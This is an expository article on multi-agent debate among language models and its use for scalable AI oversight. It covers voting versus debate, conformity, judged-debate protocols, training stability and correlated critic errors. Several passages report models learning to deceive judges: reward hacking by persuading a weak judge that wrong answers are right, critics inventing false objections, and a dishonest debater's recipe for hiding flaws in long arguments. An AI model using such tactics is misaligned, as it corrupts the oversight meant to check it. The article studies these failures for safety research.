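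The team also repeated the same debates through commercial services at temperature 0. To measure how fast the runs separated, they fitted an exponential curve to the distance between them. The same approach is used to estimate a Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby paths of a system move apart. On one health policy problem, the distance grew by about 2% per round for five copies of GPT-4.1 mini, about 6% when the copies had different roles, and about 10% for a committee of five different models without roles.

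However, a positive rate does not prove that the loop amplifies differences, because the reworded problem stays in the prompt and can push the debate in every round. Suppose the loop shrinks any difference between two runs by 10% per round, but the wording adds the same small amount each time. This loop is a contraction, yet the difference grows toward a ceiling over 20 rounds, and the team's method would give a growth rate of about 6% per round. Random variation in a commercial service can also affect every round. Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense.

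Their other comparisons are stronger evidence. When the agents judged the problem once without discussion, the recommendation usually depended less on the wording, especially for the most sensitive problems. When the agents saw only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, the measured growth fell in all four problems. So discussion seems to enlarge small differences, partly through the record of earlier arguments. A committee's debate is not necessarily a contraction, and a single transcript is a poor guide to what the committee would recommend for a reworded question.

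### Is debate better than a vote?

Peer debate became popular after Yilun Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that it improved mathematical and strategic reasoning. A group of models can also take a majority vote on their first answers, without discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two methods on seven sets of questions, using five copies of the same model. The table gives average accuracy for debates in which every copy saw every answer.

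| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Debate sometimes beat the plain vote on a single set of questions, but no form of debate tested did so on average. With the larger Qwen2.5 32B, tested on two sets, the best debates roughly matched the vote.

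Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, debate does not change an agent's expected belief in the right answer. In their model, an agent keeps a count for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. It gives answers at random in proportion to its beliefs and adds one to an answer's count each time it sees that answer.

Suppose an agent has 6 of its 10 counts on the right answer, so its belief is 0.6. If its peers have the same belief on average, then 3 of the 5 answers it sees will be right on average. Its expected count becomes 9 out of 15, which is still 0.6. A particular debate may move the agent toward the right answer or away from it, but over many debates these shifts cancel, so debate corrects as many answers as it spoils. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

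The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it can see. It also assumes that every answer counts equally, however good the argument for it, and that no agent learns anything by thinking again. These assumptions exclude most of the ways debate is supposed to help. The theorem therefore shows that just exchanging answers is not enough, but leaves open whether good arguments can do better.

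Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even when it leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged. Suppose five agents answer a question with two options, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right 68% of the time. If debate brings all five into agreement without changing their average accuracy, the group is right only 60% of the time, because the vote no longer cancels errors.

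The effect reverses on hard questions. If each agent is right 40% of the time, an independent vote is right 32% of the time, and the same kind of debate raises the group's accuracy to 40%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, found that debate tended to help more on harder question sets. They attribute this to more varied starting answers, but some of the gain could arise this way, without any real correction.

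In some experiments, debate did worse than the theorem predicts. On arithmetic problems, a single Qwen2.5 7B agent was right 81% of the time and a vote among five was right 99% of the time, but after five rounds of debate the vote was right only 67% of the time. The agents' average accuracy after debate was at most 80%, even if two of the five were right on every problem the vote got wrong. It was probably much lower, so the agents must have lost more right answers than they gained. Some agents may have failed to state their answers in a form the software could read.

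Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten different groups of three agents, with each agent running GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B. After two rounds of debate, the group's vote was less accurate than before in all ten groups on common-sense questions, seven on general knowledge and four on school mathematics. The largest loss was 12 percentage points, and the largest gain was 5.6. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, and all three models are now old.

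### Why a wrong majority can survive

If a few agents have the right answer and most have a wrong one, a vote will fail but a discussion could still succeed. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for discussion to succeed in such cases, assuming each agent sees at least three others and notices which answer most of them gave.

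When an agent disagrees with the majority it sees, it may withhold its own answer and repeat the majority's. Let h be the probability of this. An agent that does so may also adopt the majority's answer as its own belief, with probability a. If it instead states its own answer, it may prompt others to reconsider. Let c and w be the correction and corruption rates, here measured only among agents that state their answers and meet nothing but dissent. When almost everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the number of agents with the right belief by about

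1 − ha + (1 − h)(c − w)

Take a = 0.5, c = 0.8 and w = 0.2. If agents withhold dissent 30% of the time, the factor is 1.27 and the right minority grows. If they withhold it 70% of the time, the factor is 0.83 and the minority dies out. The dividing line is

h* = (c − w) / (c − w + a)

which is about 0.55 in this example.

Stability is a problem here because a group in which every agent is wrong is at a fixed point of the loop, and a few right agents are only a small disturbance to it. When the factor is below one, the loop removes that disturbance, as the small-gain theorem would suggest. The group can recover only if the wrong consensus is unstable.

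Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models on tasks where each agent held different clues and only the combined clues revealed the answer. To measure private belief, they asked each agent the same question separately and told it that no one would see the reply. This tests whether an agent's public and private answers match, but it may not measure what the model "believes".

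Discussion helped less the further a group's withholding rate rose above its threshold, as the condition predicts. Telling agents to value cohesion increased withholding. In a follow-up with four models, forcing agents always to state the majority's answer removed nearly all of the benefit of discussion. Forcing them to state their own answer helped only GPT-4o mini, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public as in private.

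Models that reason at length before answering withheld dissent less often, but they also privately adopted the majority's answer more often, which lowered their threshold. With reasoning switched off, the same models adopted the majority's answer less often, their helpful revisions outnumbered harmful ones by a wider margin, and discussion helped more. The agents in these tasks could state only a recommendation and one clue per round, so the result may not hold for debates where agents can make full arguments.

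Some recent models show the opposite problem and hardly change their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 political and social questions. The models included three versions of GPT-5.6 and the open model Qwen3.8 27B. When the instructions asked for a friendly tone, models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when the instructions asked for a hostile tone. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, a model ended on the option it had chosen before the debate.

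Qian also separated the effect of a peer's argument from the effect of being asked again, by replacing the argument with neutral filler of the same length. In exchanges where both sides leaned toward disagreement, Qwen endorsed its earlier written position less after a real argument than after filler, but the probability of its chosen option barely changed during a turn. The questions have no right answers, so this resistance to change is not necessarily a fault. But a group like this would be very stable and would correct very little, and an observer who judged it by the tone of the discussion could easily think it was less stable and corrected more.

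### When did debate help?

Debate improves accuracy when right answers spread more readily than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues created this condition by using the answer key to lock each agent's answer as soon as it was right. For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%, above the 77% from a plain vote. Locking sets the corruption rate, as used earlier for self-correction, to zero.

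Without an answer key, the researchers used the majority's answer as a guide. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, and in another they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both versions beat ordinary debate on average, but the best result, 76.3%, was slightly below the plain vote's 76.9%.

Bause and colleagues derive a more general condition by treating the group's final belief as a weighted average of the starting beliefs. The squared error of such an average equals the members' average squared error minus a term for their disagreement. If the claim in the two-agent example is true, the starting beliefs of 0.9 and 0.2 have squared errors of 0.01 and 0.64, which average 0.325. Subtracting about 0.12 for disagreement leaves a squared error of about 0.20 when both beliefs are weighted equally. The debate instead gives 89% of the weight to B, which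 started at 0.2, and this raises the group's squared error to 0.52.

Debate therefore beats a fixed average only if it shifts influence toward the agents who are better on that question, and by enough to make up for the lost disagreement. Confidence can guide this shift if confident agents are more often right, but it makes the group worse if they are confidently wrong.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to report confidence that matched their accuracy and to use one another's confidence when revising their answers. They also generated ten initial answers to each question and started the debate with the most varied five. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

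With both changes, debate beat a plain vote for both models in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. The voting figures appear to come from the models before training, so some of the gain may be due to better individual answers. Varied starting answers alone did worse than the vote in 5 of the 16 results. Choosing for variety brings in more right answers, but it also gives rare mistakes more weight than they would have in a random sample.

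Discussion also clearly beats voting when each agent knows something the others don't, as in the tasks with separate clues. Agents that share their clues can work out an answer that none could have reached alone, while a vote can't combine the clues. Merely telling copies of one model to play different experts has a less certain effect. In Choi's experiments, copies playing a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer reached 84% on medical questions after two rounds, against 82% for a vote. A similar team did worse than a vote on school mathematics in every form of debate tested.

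## Does debate before a judge contain errors, and does training for it settle?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Unlike peer debate, which has no such verdict or reward, judged debate makes one agent's reward the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

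In a first test, two agents competed to sway the output of a simple image classifier that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, the competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

A mistake can survive either because the debate ends without exposing it or because training keeps changing the debaters without settling on honest play.

### One flawed step in a long argument

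Suppose a conclusion holds only if all 100 steps behind it are correct. A judge who is right about each step 99% of the time, independently, gets all of them right only 37% of the time. Debate can avoid this by having the judge check only the step in dispute. One debater splits the argument into two halves, the other picks the half that it claims contains a mistake, and they repeat this with the chosen half. After 20 choices, an argument of about a million steps is reduced to one step.

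Irving and colleagues compare this kind of search to a result about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. If the debaters were perfect, a judge with limited time could settle any of these problems by watching a debate. The search is also hard to replace because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a version of the argument that people can follow may be far too long for a model to write out, even if the model's own route to the answer is short.

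Debate fails to expose a mistake if the second debater can't find it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges and repeatedly ran into this problem, which they call the **obfuscated arguments problem**. A dishonest debater builds a large argument with a few flawed steps, and neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only reply that there must be a flaw somewhere.

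For example, a debater might argue that a huge number is prime by dividing the smaller numbers into ranges and claiming that none of them contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that the claim is false for at least one range. But finding that range would mean factoring the number, which may take far too long.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that a dishonest debater can use on ordinary questions. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument probably contains a false claim that sounds reasonable. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

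A dishonest argument can look almost the same to the judge as an honest one, because almost all of its steps are correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw if there is one, or robust enough that a few flaws could not overturn it.

### Limiting how far judgements can move the outcome

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explicitly assumes this kind of robustness. Debater A writes out the complete argument, and debater B can object to one step, which human judges then check. Since people disagree, A also states how likely a person is to make each judgement. In the paper's example, A reviews research on caffeine and learning and gives a 3/4 chance that a person would find a certain study seriously flawed. If B objects, people assess that study,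 and A wins if the share who find it seriously flawed is close enough to 3/4.

Small misstatements could still add up over a long argument. To limit this, the theorem assumes that the argument is K-Lipschitz. Let O be the actual probabilities of the judgements and O′ any other set of probabilities. For every question,

|P(yes under O) − P(yes under O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any one judgement)

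Like the Lipschitz constant of a language model, K limits how much differences can be amplified, and it depends on the structure of the argument. Suppose the conclusion needs a "yes" from all of 100 judgements, and each is certain to be "yes". Lowering every probability from 1 to 0.99 lowers the chance of a final "yes" to 0.37, a drop 63 times as large as the drop in each judgement's probability. For smaller changes the ratio approaches 100. If the conclusion needs only a majority of 101 such judgements, the ratio stays below 1.7.

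The judges only have to catch misstatements larger than about 1/(600K), because smaller ones can together shift the outcome by only about 1/600. Detecting a misstatement of about 1/(600K) by sampling takes a number of judgements proportional to K², however long the argument is.

The theorem guarantees that an honest debater defending a true answer wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. If the answer is false, an honest critic limits any opponent's chance of winning to at most 2/5. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority would reduce the chance of a wrong result from 40% to about 2%. However, the constants are impractical, since even for K = 1 the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of a disputed step.

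The small-gain theorem requires a loop gain below one because the signal keeps going around the loop. In debate, the judgements pass through the argument only once, so K can be larger than one. A large K makes the debate take more work but doesn't make it unstable. The debate theorem reduces the judges' work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the argument's length.

The guarantee also treats human judgement as the truth. If most people misjudge a step, the debater who predicts their mistake wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a similar theorem holds for judges who are wrong about some questions.

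### Winning without finding the flaw

Because writing out the complete argument may be impossible, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to the recursive search but gives the second debater an easier task. A prover splits a claim into q subclaims, and an estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and then splits that subclaim.

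Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one, which is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate is off by about 1 point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the estimator's error, so it gets very little reward for hiding the flaw this way.

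However, a dishonest estimator could also defeat a true argument by slightly lowering the probabilities of many true subclaims. The protocol therefore requires arguments that tolerate small errors, a property the paper calls **ρ-stability**. An argument is ρ-stable if randomly changing the correct answers to its subclaims, each with probability at most ε, changes its conclusion with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and however the changes are coordinated across subclaims.

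If an argument needs all four of its true subclaims to hold, ρ is 4, because the changes can affect one subclaim at a time and each change breaks the argument. If any three of the four are enough, the argument breaks only when two fail together, so ρ is 2.

Like K, ρ is a gain for differences, but it applies to one level of the argument. Gains in a chain multiply, so an error can grow by a factor of up to ρ^d over d levels. With ρ = 2 and ten levels, that factor is about 1,000. A search that picks one of four subclaims at random at each of the ten levels would need about a million debates to find a single flaw, while prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after on the order of ρ^d debates.

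The main theorem has two parts:

- An honest prover earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim correctly.
- For any prover, some estimator can limit its average reward to that same amount times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin.

The second part doesn't require stability, so a prover can't win with a fragile argument for a false claim, but may also lose with a fragile argument for a true one. Mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense because one wrong step can ruin them, and the paper suggests leaving such steps to a proof-checking program. The estimator also needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with q, so each claim can have only a few subclaims.

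An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

A second theorem describes an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. If the assumptions hold on nearly all questions, the prover answers almost all of them correctly at every such equilibrium. The theorem doesn't prove that training reaches one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead looks for efficient protocols with a single prover, which would leave no opponent to train.

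### Can judges make use of a debate?

Both theorems assume that the judge decides the last small question reliably. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent, using a weak model as judge on code and logic problems. Debate helped in the three most capable of the five model pairings. For it to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two pairings, the judge checked much less after receiving a critique, and debate made no difference. Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

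Weak judges may sometimes do better if the two sides cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used only one pair of models, both now old.

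Rhetorical tricks can sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used a trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, and the researchers applied these equally to the right and wrong sides. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), but no single trick had a statistically significant effect.

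This experiment probably makes debate look more fragile than it is. The team kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged when they added a trick, so the opponent could not point it out. The result shows that the judge is sensitive to rhetoric, but not whether a good opponent could correct for it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), whose title gives its main finding, had debaters argue assigned sides for three rounds and did not let them concede.

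### Training as a second loop

If developers train the generator and the critic on the judge's verdicts, each keeps adapting to the other. A simple game shows why training might never settle. Let x be how much the generator prefers long arguments to short ones, and y how much weaker the critic is against long arguments than against short ones. The generator's payoff is xy and the critic's is −xy. At x = y = 0, neither can gain by changing alone.

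Suppose both take a step of size h in the direction that improves their own payoff:

x(t+1) = x(t) + h y(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) − h x(t)

If the critic is weak against long arguments, the generator shifts toward them. The critic then improves against long arguments and becomes weaker against short ones, and the generator shifts back. Squaring and adding the two equations shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + h² per step. With h = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or about 1.64 over 100 steps.

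In continuous time, the pair circles the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. Each player is then lossless, meaning it is a passive system that gives back all the energy it absorbs. The generator's stored energy x²/2 changes at the rate xy, and the critic's y²/2 changes at the rate −xy, so they pass the same energy back and forth like the weight and the frictionless spring. With separate steps, each player is an accumulator that works in rounds and has the shortage of passivity described earlier. Together, the shortages add h²(x² + y²)/2 of energy per step, which equals the growth above.

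Friction can remove that energy. Suppose each player also moves back toward zero in proportion to its own position, with damping c:

x(t+1) = x(t) + h(y(t) − c x(t))

y(t+1) = y(t) − h(x(t) + c y(t))

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − hc)² + h². With h = 0.1, this factor is below one when c is above about 0.05.

| Steps | h = 0.1, no damping | h = 0.025, no damping | h = 0.1, c = 0.1 |
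|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 1.03 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 2.70 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

Smaller steps only slow the growth, while damping stops it but can change where the players settle. If the equilibrium were at x = y = 1 and the damping still pulled toward zero with c = 0.1, the players would settle at about 0.89 and 1.09.

### Learning rules that settle

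Two kinds of friction do not move the equilibrium. The first comes from Abdelraouf and colleagues. They use the term "finite regret" for the guarantee that passive learners have against any fixed strategy. Several standard learning rules have finite regret but fail to converge in zero-sum games. One of them, replicator dynamics, is lossless, like the players above.

Their modified rules keep a slowly moving average of each learner's strategy and penalise departures from it. The penalty removes energy while the strategy is changing and falls to zero when it stops. The team proves that the modified rules still have finite regret, and notes that they can converge in zero-sum games where the standard rules don't.

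Anticipation has a similar effect. If each player in the xy game responds to where its opponent will be after the next step, the generator's update becomes x + h(y − hx). This is the damped rule with c = h, so the last column of the table applies, but the resting point does not move. Abdelraouf and Shamma prove that an anticipatory form of replicator dynamics earns at least as much total reward as the standard form, whatever the payoffs.

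The most general convergence theorem from Abdelraouf and colleagues covers every learner with finite regret, but only in strictly contractive games. If F(s) lists the payoffs when the players use strategies s, a game is contractive if

(s − r) · (F(s) − F(r)) ≤ 0

for any two strategies s and r, and strictly contractive if the product is zero only when s = r. In the xy game it is always zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. The analysis also assumes continuous time and payoffs that depend only on the current strategies. Delay can break the guarantee. When payoff information lags, replicator dynamics lose finite regret, and in one example they earn an average of −0.106 although either fixed choice would earn 0.

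Park and Bezerra (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Finite-Population Games*, allow for delay, noise and a finite number of agents. Their learning rule penalizes deviation from a reference strategy, which gives it a surplus of passivity equal to the strength of the penalty. In simulations with ten agents dividing up tasks, this rule performed better under noise and delay than a standard rule without a surplus, though too strong a penalty made the results more variable. But the analysis assumes that the game has a single equilibrium and that the reference strategy is already that equilibrium. Developers of language models often use a similar penalty, with an earlier version of the model as the reference. This probably adds damping too, but it pulls the model toward its old behaviour, which may be wrong.

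### What happened when researchers trained debaters

The best test so far on capable models comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to both write and criticise solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout, judged whether each final answer was correct, and its verdicts set the rewards. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

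| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers known | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, but its effect on later training mattered more. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge that wrong answers were right, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak for many training steps. In real use, developers often lack the correct answers they would need to detect when accuracy has peaked, so they need a training loop that keeps accuracy near its peak.

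Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training stable, which is the change between the first two columns of the earlier table. They also limited critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. The team thinks debate training probably leads to fooling the judge unless something restricts the players.

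The model learned to fool an even weaker judge sooner, but giving the generator a rebuttal made up for this. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, but its debaters had not been trained to debate. An untrained critic may leave little to rebut, while a trained one may learn to make misleading objections.

A similar experiment had a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, and the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could solve most of the easier problems before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

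Steady accuracy doesn't prove that the debaters have settled. They could keep changing tactics, as in the xy game, while the share of correct answers stays the same. The passivity theorems can't show whether the debaters settle either, because they apply to separate learners, and here both roles share one set of weights.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) argues that debate could keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its company's work. The argument rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, skill at debate implies that it is mostly honest, it stays honest during use, and its work can tolerate some errors. Training that never settled would undermine the third claim and perhaps the first.

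### A model trained on its own judgements

A model can also train without an opponent. In self-rewarding training, it writes answers, scores them itself and learns to prefer the ones it scored highly. The improved model then repeats the process. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that a simplified version of this training converges. In that version, an answer's score is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so the model learns to prefer answers it was already likely to produce.

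They track the average of 1/(probability of the model's own most likely answer), taken over all prompts. They call this the policy condition number, κ. It equals 1 if the model is always certain and is large if the model spreads its probability over many answers. After T rounds,

κ(T) ≤ U + qᵀ(κ(0) − U)

where U is a fixed level and q is below one. The effect of the initial uncertainty therefore shrinks by a constant factor each round, and more training examples per round make q smaller. From this, Fu and colleagues derive a limit on how often the final model lacks confidence in its own top answer.

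The theorem does not cover whether that answer is correct. In the ideal case, each update raises all the probabilities to the same power, greater than 1, and rescales them to add up to 1. If the power is 2 and the model starts with 60% on a wrong answer and 40% on the right one, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over four rounds. κ falls toward 1, its best possible value, even though the model is becoming certain of a wrong answer.

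The update that Fu and colleagues describe as a contraction reduces a model's uncertainty, not the distance between models. A second model that started with 60% on the right answer would become certain of that answer instead, so the two models would move apart. The loop has a stable fixed point at each answer, and the answer the model initially favors determines which one it reaches, regardless of how confident the model was at the start.

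The proof also assumes that the model's top answer keeps a minimum probability, and a minimum lead over the runner-up, on every prompt in every round. These assumptions rule out many of the cases in which the top answer might change. In the ideal version, accuracy can still improve, because the model ends up always giving what was initially its most likely answer. If that answer is right on 70% of questions, accuracy approaches 70%, even if random samples from the original model were right less often. More rounds can't raise accuracy above that level, because they add no information about the truth.

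## What happens when the critic shares the generator's mistakes?

A model that learns only from its own judgements can't unlearn a mistake it makes with high confidence. A separate critic can correct the generator, but only where the critic is more accurate. If both models wrongly rate a medicine as safe in pregnancy, the critic approves the wrong advice, and it stays in the text through later rounds.

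### Errors that no round removes

Let v be the share of answers that are wrong in ways the critic can see, and s the share that are wrong in ways the critic shares. If each round fixes a fraction r of the visible errors and spoils no right answers, then after t rounds

share of wrong answers = s + (1 − r)ᵗ v

Suppose 20% of answers start out wrong, the critic shares the mistake in half of those, and each round fixes 80% of the other wrong answers. Then s and v are both 10% and r is 0.8.

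| Rounds completed | Wrong answers | Wrong answers the critic can see | Correction rate c in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 12% | 2% | 13% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 3 | 10.08% | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| Limit | 10% | 0% | 0% |

After three rounds of this loop, the critic objects to fewer than one answer in a thousand, although one in ten is wrong. The loop is stable, since errors the critic can detect shrink by 80% per round, but it lacks detectability, because the critic's output can go to zero while the error does not. Because c falls from round to round, the two-rate formula overestimates the final accuracy, as it did for mistakes that the generator could never fix.

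A weaker critic can be the better choice if it shares fewer of the generator's errors. Suppose a second critic shares only a quarter of those errors but catches 40% of the others per round. After one round it leaves 14% of answers wrong, compared with 12% for the first critic. After two rounds both leave 10.4% wrong. With further rounds the weaker critic leaves fewer wrong answers than the first, and its error rate approaches 5%.

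Real errors don't divide neatly into shared and unshared. A critic might notice a particular mistake one time in twenty, and the shared part then shrinks slowly instead of staying fixed.

### Why raw agreement misleads

To estimate s, a developer needs to know how often two models get the same questions wrong. The share of questions on which they agree is a poor guide, because accurate models agree mostly when both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time with independent errors. Both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Two independent models with 50% accuracy match on only 50%.

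An older measure called error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed match − match expected by chance) / (1 − match expected by chance)

If two models are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, their error consistency is 0 when each is 90% accurate, but 0.64 when each is 50% accurate. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues therefore built a variant, CAPA, that counts only identical answers as agreement and weights them by the probability each model gives them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

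The ordinary correlation coefficient ρ is the easiest to connect to a correction loop. Mark each model's wrong answers with 1 and its right answers with 0, and let ρ be the correlation between the two lists. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, then

share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If both models are wrong 20% of the time, they are both wrong on 4% of questions when ρ = 0 and on 10% when ρ = 0.375. So a critic that shares half of the generator's errors, as in the example above, needs only a moderate correlation. (With more than two possible answers, both models can be wrong in different ways, which gives the critic a reason to object.)

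All of these measures except a version of raw agreement need an answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) looked for shared errors without one. They asked 15 open models from five families about pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this must share an error, whichever claim is false.

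However, if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers can't show how often this happens, because swapping which claim is true would leave every observation the same. On three sets of claims, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, while the contradictions certified only 2% to 11%.

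### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Kim and colleagues compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Models choosing at random among the wrong options would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% for legal questions.

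Random choice is a generous baseline, since good exam questions include tempting wrong options that people who don't know the answer would also pick more often than the others. But a shared mistake harms a correction loop equally whether it comes from common training data or is easy to make.

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. But models with different brand names aren't necessarily different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

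Both Kim's team and Goel's found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. This is worrying for anyone who hopes better critics will solve the problem, but part of the trend may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their remaining "errors".

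Shared mistakes also distort the marks that models give one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy (the remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Qwen2.5 7B had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

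In Kim's data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A judge that believes a wrong answer accepts it from others and rejects the right one. In a loop, rejecting the right answer may do more damage than accepting the wrong one. If the generator happens to answer correctly, the critic objects, and the revision may replace the right answer with the mistake both models tend to make. The shared mistake is then a stable fixed point, like a wrong consensus in peer debate.

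### How many judges is a panel worth?

Adding more critics helps only as far as their errors differ. Suppose n judges each make an error with variance σ², and any two of these errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

A panel of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

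m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

However many judges join, m can't exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 3 judges count as | 9 judges count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

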